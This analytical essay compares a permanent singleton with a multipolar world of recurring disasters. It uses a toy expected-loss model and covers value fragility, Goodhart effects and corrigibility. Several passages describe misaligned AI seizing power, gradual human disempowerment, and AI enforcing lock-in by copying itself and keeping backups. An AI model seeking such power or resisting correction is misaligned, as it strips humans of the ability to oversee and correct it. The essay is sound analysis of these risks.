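# Permanent AI lock-in or recurring catastrophe: how value fragility, discounting and risk attitudes decide which future scores worse

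## The two futures and a simple way to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence could put the whole world under the lasting control of one agent, or it could leave power with many actors who cannot restrain one another. In the first future, if the agent has the wrong goals, nobody may ever be able to correct it. In the second, wars, engineered pandemics and other disasters may keep happening because no one has the authority to stop them. Steps against one danger can worsen the other. For example, a central authority strong enough to suppress these disasters could also make a mistake permanent.

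Which future is worse in expectation depends on how much value a wrong goal destroys, whether civilisation recovers from disasters, how much the distant future counts, and how a decision-maker weighs risk. A small model with five numbers can show how these assumptions interact.

### Singletons and multipolar worlds

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

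The definition does not specify who or what rules, or how. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom also counted cases with no ruler in the ordinary sense, such as a population whose members have all come to accept the same basic values, or a moral code that spreads to everyone because it rewards those who follow it. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, and a machine singleton might do little more than guarantee security, so that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

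A narrower definition of "singleton" works better for comparing futures. Here it means a single agent or decision-making body, whether an AI, a state or a coalition, with lasting control of the world. In a multipolar world, several powerful actors, human or AI, persist and none controls the rest.

In Bostrom's account, the different singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. Arms races are one example. Another is a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts if there is no singleton. Competition may also slowly select for ways of living that nobody values, and only an agency above the competitors could change what gets selected.

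The drawback of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, technology comes in from abroad, and reformers can point to better-run societies. Bostrom observed that none of these protections would operate in a bad singleton. A good one might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason. Lesser drawbacks include extra layers of bureaucracy, and a possibly much larger one arises if somebody tries to create the singleton by force while opponents still have weapons.

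In the AI literature, the usual route to a singleton is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defined the phrase more strictly as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents. Many prediction problems grow so fast in difficulty that a modest edge in computing power adds very little foresight, and Takahashi concluded that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival. A singleton could also form by agreement, perhaps after a war that frightened everyone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, citing the trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nations and international bodies. The trend is real, but it covers only a few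 thousand years and has not yet produced a singleton.

### Why counting the powers is not enough

Whether a world is a singleton or multipolar doesn't determine whether it is free or tyrannical, safe or chaotic. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a democratic republic and a benevolent machine, and a singleton with good goals would be a well-run world that had solved its coordination problems.

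Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a balance among AI systems would not necessarily protect humans from them, though many people naturally assume it would. His concern is that nearly all humans could permanently lose power to misaligned AI systems, those whose objectives lead them to seek power in ways their designers did not intend. This could happen through one system or through many that compete and bargain among themselves. He compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it. If most leading AI systems sought power in misaligned ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth, the human position would be tenuous however many systems there were.

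Unlike Carlsmith's scenario, the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for roughly 70% of it. If AI became the cheaper and better worker in nearly every role, firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that dropped it. Wages would shrink, and consumers would have less power to steer production. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and companies enriched by automation could lobby against attempts to reverse it. Each change would make the others harder to resist, until the loss of human influence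 was effectively irreversible.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, with no single culprit or defining event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this story assumes AI will spread fairly smoothly and with little opposition, when geopolitical rivalry, class tension and near-religious disagreement about the technology make a volatile and branching history more likely. That seems a fair complaint about the path, and it gives some reason to doubt that disempowerment would be inevitable, since people who fight back sometimes win. But it gives no reason to think that having many powers is itself a safeguard, because the conflicts it describes are among those powers.

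To compare the two futures, we have to consider how good or bad each one is, as well as how many actors it contains.

### Lock-in, catastrophe and expected loss

Lock-in is a state in which the goals or institutions that steer the future stay fixed for a very long time. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Guive Assadi use the term more strictly, for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think such a state is at least as likely to arrive this century as human extinction.

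They give two main mechanisms for lock-in. First, an AI system with general human-level ability could enforce a constitution indefinitely because, unlike a human guardian, it can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals have not drifted. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that AI surveillance would help a regime find its dissenters, and that a global government would have no rival states to bring it down. Second, if a star system is far easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that settle space first may keep their territories and their values for good.

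The second mechanism is lock-in without a singleton. A singleton without lock-in is also possible, since a world republic could hold power forever while its voters kept changing its aims. The trouble feared in the first future requires both lasting control and a fixed goal that is wrong. How long such a state could endure is a separate and disputed question.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential catastrophe as one that either annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Extinction is therefore one case among several. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives another example, an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Permanence is central to these definitions. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as an "endurable"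 risk, horrible for its victims but something from which humanity could eventually recover, and contrasted it with "terminal" risks. Following that contrast, this report uses "setback" for a catastrophe from which civilisation recovers after some time, and "terminal catastrophe" for one after which the lost value can never be regained.

It is hard to compare the two futures by their probability of existential catastrophe because the word "drastically" in its definition has no clear threshold. A locked-in regime that wasted 90% of the future's value would surely count and one that wasted 5% would not, but 50% is hard to classify. Counting only catastrophes would also ignore the 5% loss, although 5% of a very long future is a great deal.

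Expected loss avoids the cut-off. It compares each future with a reference future in which things go well throughout, and takes the probability-weighted share of the reference future's value that is lost. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, similarly measured the loss from an existential catastrophe by how much value would have come to exist without it. Calculating a share requires a zero point, and Greaves supplies one by defining the value of humanity's future as what would disappear if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct. An empty world then scores zero, and a world of mass suffering would score below zero, though the simplest version of the model leaves that possibility aside.

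### The baseline model

Let the reference future yield one unit of value per century for T = 10,000 centuries, or a million years. That is a short span by the standards of the field. Bostrom, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, supposed that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the reference future, in centuries | 10,000 |
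| g | Probability that the singleton's goal is wrong | 0.5 |
| f | Loss fraction: share of value destroyed if the goal is wrong | 0.5 |
| r | Catastrophes per century of normal life in the multipolar world | 0.1 |
| d | Centuries of value that each catastrophe costs | 1 |

Nobody has measured g or f. The values here are illustrations, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

With probability 1 − g, the singleton's goal is right and the world gets the full 10,000 units. With probability g, the goal is wrong and a fraction f of each century's value is lost. The expected loss is therefore gf. At the baseline, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25% of the reference future's value, which is 2,500 units.

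The multipolar world alternates between good periods and recoveries. If catastrophes strike at rate r during normal life, a good period lasts 1/r centuries on average. Then comes a catastrophe, and the world produces nothing of value for d centuries. An average cycle therefore lasts 1/r + d centuries, of which 1/r are good, and the share of value that the world keeps is

(1/r) / (1/r + d) = 1 / (1 + rd).

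With r = 0.1 and d = 1, ten good centuries follow each lost one. The world keeps 10/11 of the value and loses 1/11, about 9.1%. Over the whole span this comes to roughly 909 catastrophes and 909 lost units. (The world starts in a good period, so the exact loss is smaller by a fraction of a century, which hardly matters over a million years.)

On these numbers the singleton has the larger expected loss, 25% against 9.1%, even though the other future contains hundreds of disasters that each wipe out a century. This is because the damage from each disaster is limited, unlike the damage from a wrong goal, and the gaps between disasters are long compared with the time recovery takes.

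How wrong would the singleton's goal have to be for the two futures to come out level? Setting the losses equal gives gf = rd/(1 + rd), and so

f = rd / (g(1 + rd)) = 0.0909 / 0.5 ≈ 0.18.

The break-even loss fraction is about 18%. At the baseline, the singleton is preferable if a wrong goal destroys less than that share of the future's value, and the multipolar world is preferable if it destroys more. The comparison therefore depends heavily on value fragility, that is, on whether a slightly wrong permanent goal destroys a little value or nearly all of it.

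The other assumptions have break-even points too. With f at 0.5, the two futures score equally if the chance of a wrong goal falls to 18%. Below 9.1%, the singleton would score better even if a wrong goal destroyed everything. The multipolar world would lose 25% only if rd reached one third. That could mean a century-long collapse after every three good centuries, on average, or the original rate of catastrophe with recoveries that take more than three hundred years.

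T does not appear in either formula because a future ten times as long has ten times the gains and losses on both sides, which leaves the percentages unchanged. This holds only because the multipolar world always recovers. If some losses are permanent, the length of the future becomes one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

The recovering world also depends on more specific conditions than it seems to. Bostrom discussed "recurrent collapse", an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and thought it required an unusual cause that was strong enough to bring down global civilisation, too weak to kill everyone, and liable to return each time people rebuilt. His case is harsher than the baseline because humanity never reaches technological maturity, while the baseline world returns to full value each time. But the baseline raises the same question of what could cause 909 catastrophes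 without any of them being too severe for the world to recover.

### The Strong World Government case

MacAskill and Assadi present the same trade-off as a single decision. They imagine that advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments can form a strong world government or carry on as they are. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

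They argue against a rule that Bostrom named Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok favours the world government because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe. But expected value is higher without the world government, since a 99% chance of a future worth 1 has an expected value of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the certain future under the world government.

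MacAskill and Assadi have a formula that separates the two effects. Write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with subscript b for the status quo and x for the action. The change in expected value is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, a net loss.

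In the baseline's notation, this is a singleton with g = 1 and f = 0.05, since the flaw is certain and small. With a 5% loss, such a government would be worse than the divided world in the example, which loses 1%, but better than the baseline multipolar world, which loses 9.1%.

It depends also on a detail of the example that is easy to read past. The 1% risk applies to this century. What about the next? The danger comes from a technology that small groups can use, and nothing in the story takes that technology away. Suppose, then, that the risk recurs at 1% per century for as long as the world stays divided. The probability that civilisation survives n centuries is 0.99 to the power n:

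- after one century, 0.990;
- after five centuries, 0.951;
- after six centuries, 0.941.

By the end of the sixth century the divided world's chance of still existing has dropped below the 0.95 that the world government secures. If the risk lasts six centuries or more and most of the future's value lies beyond them, the verdict reverses. (On a running total of value since the start, the world government pulls ahead a little later, in the tenth century, because the divided world enjoys better early centuries.)

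The reversal requires that the danger returns and that the government's protection lasts. A government that removed the 1% risk for only one century, while the 5% loss continued forever, would lose more value than it saved. The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a related result with a simple century-by-century model of existential risk. A summary of his paper *High risk, low reward* explains why cutting the risk in one century is worth less in this model than people tend to expect. If the risk is high, humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much, and if it is low, there is little risk to cut.

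The divided world might also end the risk itself, for example through better vaccines or air filtration that makes engineered pandemics containable. Let q be the probability, at the end of each century that humanity survives, that such a defence ends the risk for good. The chance of ever reaching safety is then 0.99q / (0.01 + 0.99q), which equals 0.95 when q is about 0.19. Refusing the world government therefore remains the right choice only if a lasting defence has roughly a one-in-five chance or better of arriving each century.

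Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, also published a short summary of it, *Against Maxipok*. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the summary, one commenter doubted that a 5% loss is typical. The commenter suggested that most things that could be locked in and that lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the value the future could otherwise have had. Maxipok would then count them as existential catastrophes. With a 90% loss instead of 5%, a recurring 1% risk would have to last about 230 centuries, rather than six, to make the world government the better choice. The commenter offered the larger loss as an intuition and gave no derivation, but the original 5% is also a stipulation.

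The same commenter complained that a rule of thumb cannot be false. Bostrom did present Maxipok as, at best, a rule of thumb, and one contrived case in which it fails is weak evidence about how often it gives good advice. This objection partly defends Maxipok, but it does not affect the comparison between the two futures, which depends only on the numbers.

### Four simplifications

Both calculations assume a good deal. The baseline makes four simplifications, and changing any of them can change the ranking.

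This comparison treats outcomes as permanent, so a wrong goal stays in place for all 10,000 centuries and the multipolar world stays multipolar. But a regime that looks permanent may fall, and Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last. If the baseline singleton collapsed after 100 centuries and the world then recovered fully, its expected loss would be 25 units instead of 2,500. The multipolar world might also turn into a singleton. Takahashi explicitly leaves this possibility open, since a temporary lead gained by luck can become decisive if the leader exploits it before the others catch up. Some of the 909 catastrophes might also be terminal. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation, the probability of surviving all of them would be only about 40%.

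The baseline also gives the multipolar world full value between catastrophes, which assumes that peace among rivals makes for a good future. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe could reduce the value of such a world without any distinct catastrophe. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues more broadly that competition between actors can push the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, as it plausibly did with the rise of agriculture. A steady shortfall of only 17.5% in the good centuries would bring the multipolar world down to the singleton's level.

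The comparison does not discount the future, so a unit of value in the last century counts as much as a unit in the first, a million years earlier. Most governments and most people do discount the future when they assess ordinary projects. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether they should do so when assessing the fate of civilisation.

Finally, the baseline is neutral about risk, so it ranks futures by their average loss and ignores the spread. The singleton's 25% average comes from an equal chance of losing nothing or losing half of everything. The multipolar world's loss averages 9.1%, and its total will nearly always fall between about 850 and 970 units because it is spread over so many independent catastrophes. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would see a wider gap between the two futures than the averages show.

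## How much value a slightly wrong permanent goal destroys

The baseline's loss fraction f of 0.5 was illustrative, and the ranking depends on whether the loss from a real error would be above or below the break-even point of about 18%. Many people who worry about AI would put it far above that point because of value fragility, the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values leaves little of what is valuable by the right ones.

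The claim goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. His examples are minds that lack just one part of human value. A mind without boredom replays a single optimised experience until the end of time. A mind that wants pleasant feelings but does not care whether they reflect anything real feels that it has helped a friend when it has not. A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. He thought that more than one omission, though not every omission, would destroy this much value. He expected even a good future to contain strange beings with incomprehensible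 aims, and he did not object to that.

### Three questions inside the claim

Carlsmith has since stated the thesis more exactly, in terms of utility functions, which are rules that score every possible outcome. In Carlsmith's version, the long-term outcome that a slightly wrong utility function ranks highest is probably close to worthless according to the right one. That is a claim about two scoring rules. A forecast about a singleton needs answers to three questions:

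- Do slightly different values lead to very different futures when an agent optimises hard for them?
- Do minds that start out similar arrive at the same values after reflection?
- Would a real agent in control of the world optimise that hard?

The answers can vary independently. Reflection might lead many different starting points to the same values, even if any remaining difference would be ruinous. Or people might disagree forever but lose little, because each would find the others' favourite futures fairly good. If the ruling agent never pushes its goal to an extreme, the other two questions matter much less.

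### From a small error to a large loss

The usual argument for divergence rests on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* sets out a version called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong proxy for the right values agrees with them on familiar options, partly because that is where people checked it. An agent that chooses only among familiar options therefore does well by both. A much stronger agent searches a much larger space, including arrangements of matter that nobody has considered, and picks whichever one scores highest on the proxy. If the proxy and the right values no longer agree in that larger space, a top score carries no information about true value. The expected value of the result is then that of a random arrangement of matter, which is roughly zero.

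Carlsmith adds that somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. A simple bound shows how much depends on this. Let V be the true value of a future and W its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any possible future. If x is the truly best future and y is the one the proxy ranks highest, then

V(y) ≥ W(y) − ε ≥ W(x) − ε ≥ V(x) − 2ε.

The agent loses at most 2ε, however hard it optimises. If the error is everywhere at most 5% of the best future's value, f cannot exceed 0.1. Values that are close everywhere are therefore not fragile. The argument works only if the values are close in familiar cases but far apart in some others.

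A goal can be slightly wrong because it leaves out something people value. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved an early result about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. Each attribute has a minimum level, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. They showed that if the agent keeps increasing the value of its objective until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because anything above that ties up resources the agent could use for the attributes in its objective. They also gave conditions under which the person's total utility becomes arbitrarily low, which depend on how bad those minimums are for the person.

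The person in their model could avoid much of the damage by updating the objective along the way. Lock-in rules that remedy out.

Giving something too little weight is much less dangerous than omitting it. Suppose there are five goods, and value is the geometric mean of the resources each receives, so the best policy is to split resources equally. An agent that maximises the same kind of function with the wrong weights will spend on each good in proportion to its weight. If it gives one good half its proper weight and splits the difference equally among the other four, it loses about 4% of the value. At a tenth of the proper weight it loses 26%, and at a hundredth, 52%. It loses everything only when the weight is zero, which is the case that Yudkowsky's examples and the 2020 theorem both concern.

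Later work looks at errors that vary from one option to the next. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, across a wide range of environments, training agents on a proxy reward very often helps at first and then hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an even worse case, where the expected true value falls without limit.

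The effect of the tail is easiest to see with an agent that picks the top-scoring option from an enormous number, where each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. If values and errors both follow a bell curve, the chosen option has both a high true value and a large positive error. Counting an average option as worth nothing, the agent captures a share of the attainable value equal to the correlation between score and value, and more optimisation does not reduce that share. A correlation of 0.9 gives f = 0.1, and the break-even loss of 18% corresponds to a correlation of 0.82.

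But if the errors have heavy tails and true value does not, optimising the proxy does no better than not optimising at all, and f is close to 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. When only the errors are heavy-tailed, the winning option almost certainly ranks first because of an extreme error.

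These calculations assume that the error is unrelated to the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. It finds that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both the true value and the error have light tails. For a heavy-tailed error, it gives an example in which over-optimisation occurs. Nobody knows which kind of tail the errors of a world-ruling system would have, so we have a mathematical condition for fragility but don't know whether it holds.

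### Many factors multiplied together

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill list many possible near misses. They begin with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, happy and at peace, on an Earth with its nature restored, and argue that even this world could miss most of what was possible.

One of their examples is wellbeing. Some philosophers think only conscious experience matters, while others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. The two camps give similar advice today, because health, money and education help people on either account. But an advanced civilisation could fill the world with machines that feel permanent bliss but have no friends and learn nothing. The second camp would think such a world had lost almost everything of value. If the first camp is right, a world of friendship and achievement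 might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

Population ethics gives another example. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, the best future may contain vast numbers of fairly modest lives, but that same future could be a disaster if only wellbeing above some positive threshold counts. A singleton could get this wrong, or make mistakes about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems, without any citizen complaining.

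Moorhouse and MacAskill capture the idea with a toy model in which the future's value is the product of N factors. Each factor is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5, so the expected value of the product is 0.5 to the power N. With five factors,

0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. One very low factor can give an otherwise excellent future a low score. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

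Using an expected value of 0.03 directly in the baseline would give f ≈ 0.97. That is too high for a slightly wrong goal, because factors drawn evenly from 0 to 1 describe a world that nobody is steering towards the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill are explicit that they are asking how the future would go without serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcome. A singleton with nearly the right goal would do well on most factors. If all five were 0.9, their product would be 0.59 and f would be 0.41. To keep f below 0.18, each of the five factors would have to be about 0.96, or 0.99 if there were twenty factors.

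Multiplication sets a demanding standard even for a well-aimed goal, but it is an assumption that the factors multiply. If good things can partly make up for one another, the value of the future might instead be an average of the factors, and five factors at 0.9 would then give f = 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by comparing the future to a person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain. The analogy is persuasive for pain but less so for diversity or autonomy, where a moderate shortfall seems to leave much of the value intact.

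They also measure futures against a high standard, the best feasible future, which they set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* says that MacAskill earlier estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would realise less than 1% of its potential value, and that he has since revised this figure. *Better Futures* uses a figure of under 10%, which MacAskill describes as close to his view. In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Fin Moorhouse warned against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren, since it might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. Such a high standard pushes f towards 1, but it also means that the peaceful centuries of a multipolar world fall far short.

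### Which theories of value forgive a near miss

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. On an easygoing view, a slightly wrong permanent goal destroys little value.

On the fussiest plausible views, value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to good ends. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a society that filled only the Milky Way with ideal lives would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. How the resources are used also matters. On these views, each region of space adds its own value to the total, so the best future finds the arrangement of matter and energy that yields the most value per unit and repeats it as often as possible. If that arrangement is far better than any other, a goal of producing a different one would lose nearly all the possible value.

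Their evidence that the best uses of resources are far better than others comes partly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said that the bliss of his epileptic episodes was worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that both men were probably exaggerating, but they also cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A singleton that chose a use of resources half as good as the best would have an f of 0.5, which is also the baseline.

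If the best outcome is far better than most others, resources used without much thought for value will do badly. But that alone doesn't make a slightly wrong goal ruinous, because an agent with almost the right goal is looking for the best outcome and may end up near it. The loss depends on how steeply value falls off around the best outcome, and Russell and Dostoevsky don't help settle that.

A proportional view also has the strange implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is one reason to adopt a bounded view, which puts a ceiling on how much value there can be. As a future approaches the ceiling, further improvements add less and less value, so mistakes destroy less too. The table compares a proportional view with a bounded one that values x units of good at 1 − e⁻ˣ, assuming the best future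 contains ten units.

| Share of the possible good that the wrong goal produces | f if value is proportional | f if value is bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

On the bounded view, a goal that wastes half of everything destroys almost no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views do not behave like this. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain countless other civilisations, then humanity's contribution moves the total only slightly. The value curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so in practice the view treats value as proportional to what humanity achieves.

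The ceiling might apply only to the difference humanity makes. Such a view can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value. It also needs a rule for combining good and bad. Suppose the good and the bad go through separate curves and the results are added. If one star system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the ceiling, and bad things count as heavily as good ones, one star system of misery subtracts half the maximum. A civilisation spread across 10²² star systems would then fall short of a mostly great future if just one of them were miserable.

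The view could instead subtract the bad from the good first and then apply diminishing returns to the total. That version does give near misses a high score. But suppose a universe contains millions of galaxies of good and bad that exactly cancel out, so that it is worth the same as extinction. The view implies that adding one pleasant solar system would make this universe mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe and conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

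Their conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The case against the forgiving view relies on intuitions about how value adds up on a cosmic scale, but proportional views conflict with equally strong intuitions about gambles with extinction. Their own definition of value uses such gambles, since a future is worth 0.82 if it is exactly as good as an 82% chance of the best future with an 18% chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse to trade a flawed but decent permanent regime for that gamble puts the regime's f below the break-even point, though the refusal might express caution about risk rather than a view about value.

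### Futures worth less than nothing

Everything so far leaves out worlds with so much suffering that they score below an empty one. For these worlds, f exceeds 1. If a wrong goal produced a world as bad as the reference future is good, f would be 2.

This could happen without anybody wanting suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill think factory farming alone may outweigh most or all gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries, although few people intend animals to suffer. The balance also depends on how much suffering counts. MacAskill tentatively estimates that it deserves about four to ten times the weight of happiness. At a weight of ten, a world with one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness is worth no more than an empty one.

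A goal that is almost right may be more dangerous than one that is far off. An agent that only wants paperclips has little reason to keep minds around, whereas an agent with nearly human values would fill the world with them, and an error in how it treated them could be worse than extinction. Suppose most wrong goals destroy only 10% of the future's value, but a few have an f of 2. If just over 4% of wrong goals are of the second kind, average f reaches the break-even point of 18%.

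### Whether human rulers would do better

Carlsmith observes that extremal Goodhart applies to human values too. A state or coalition that became the singleton could therefore still make the worst errors, although many people would expect its human values to prevent them. By Yudkowsky's standards, some of Carlsmith's friends would ruin the universe, because they see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss or with pleasant lives inside a simulation. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, think alike in many ways, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, who likened moral theories to San Francisco-area train lines that share track for many stops and then separate towards opposite ends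 of the map.

Reflection might make people's values converge again. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, expects it to make AI systems' goals diverge, because their minds will be messy and their final goals will depend on how each one resolves its inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing in reality corrects a utility function. Carlsmith replies that human minds are messy too. Anyone who expects reflection to make AI systems diverge therefore needs to explain why it would make people converge.

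Taken to its extreme, the fragility argument implies that one could trust no mind with the future except one's own at this moment, since even reading a book might change one's values slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He believes many people would do much better with the universe than fill it with paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values do only tolerable damage even under strong optimisation, and the general argument for fragility is too strong. Otherwise, we should fear a human singleton nearly as much as an artificial one.

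### Grace's objection: small errors may have small effects

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from the same disagreement among people but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Human values span a range, and even one person might reach different values depending on how a period of reflection happened to go. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than some other human in charge. Grace concedes that this could still be a huge loss for someone who would get a far better future by ruling personally, but she doubts the gap is that large.

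Grace also questions whether Yudkowsky's examples represent the errors that training would produce. Leaving out boredom sets an entire component of value to zero. A face without a nose also looks wrong, but systems trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. In 2009 it seemed natural to imagine programmers writing human values down from memory, and Grace suspects that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after the method changed. She could not describe a utility function that would be disastrous yet close enough to human values to come out of extensive training.

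Moorhouse and MacAskill have since suggested candidate mistakes, such as the one about wellbeing. A system could learn everything people say about happiness and still have to choose between theories that fit those statements equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help much.

The face analogy is also weak because a generator of faces produces typical faces, while a maximiser would look for the most face-like object possible. Carlsmith discusses the same contrast with cats. A classifier can recognise unfamiliar cats reliably even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours, but a search for the most cat-like image possible is directly exposed to every flaw in that concept. Current systems produce quite reasonable pictures when asked for a maximally cat-like image. Searching for the input that makes a classifier most confident would be a harsher test, and Carlsmith thinks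 it unclear which test is the right one.

Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says his recent book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not rely heavily on the old thesis because present technology is too crude to get that close to the intended goal. He expects systems to get parts of the goal roughly right in training and then pursue something very different outside it. If so, f would be high even if small errors were harmless, because the actual errors would be large.

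Grace also questions how hard real agents optimise. A strict maximiser would seek control of everything that could affect its goal. But strict maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real agent falls short of it, somewhere on a scale of optimisation with thermostats at the low end. A system built from a huge number of if-then rules could tidy a house reliably without searching for strange new ways to do it. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace accepts that there is pressure towards coherence, but nobody has measured its strength.

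In the baseline, a permanent singleton lasts a million years, which would give weak pressures ample time to add up. But a singleton has no rivals that might force it to get more out of its resources, and a world republic that held somewhat wrong values and pursued them without much intensity might never reach the extremes where those values and the right ones favor different outcomes.

### Safe motives that need not match ours

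Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that hard optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals leaves a nearly worthless world. He replies, in the eighth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that developers do not have to build an AI with such goals. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so good that it can safely optimise the universe without correction, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect values but does not seize control. Carlsmith recommends something close to the corrigible kind, AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to take power.

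An error in an AI's values matters less when the AI uses them to refuse actions than when it pursues them as goals. Imagine one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in a few odd cases. If each had to maximise its concept across the universe, the results could differ enormously. If each uses its concept only to reject dishonest actions, schmonesty needs to give acceptable answers only in the situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to classifying cats, which image systems do well enough even though they make mistakes a human wouldn't.

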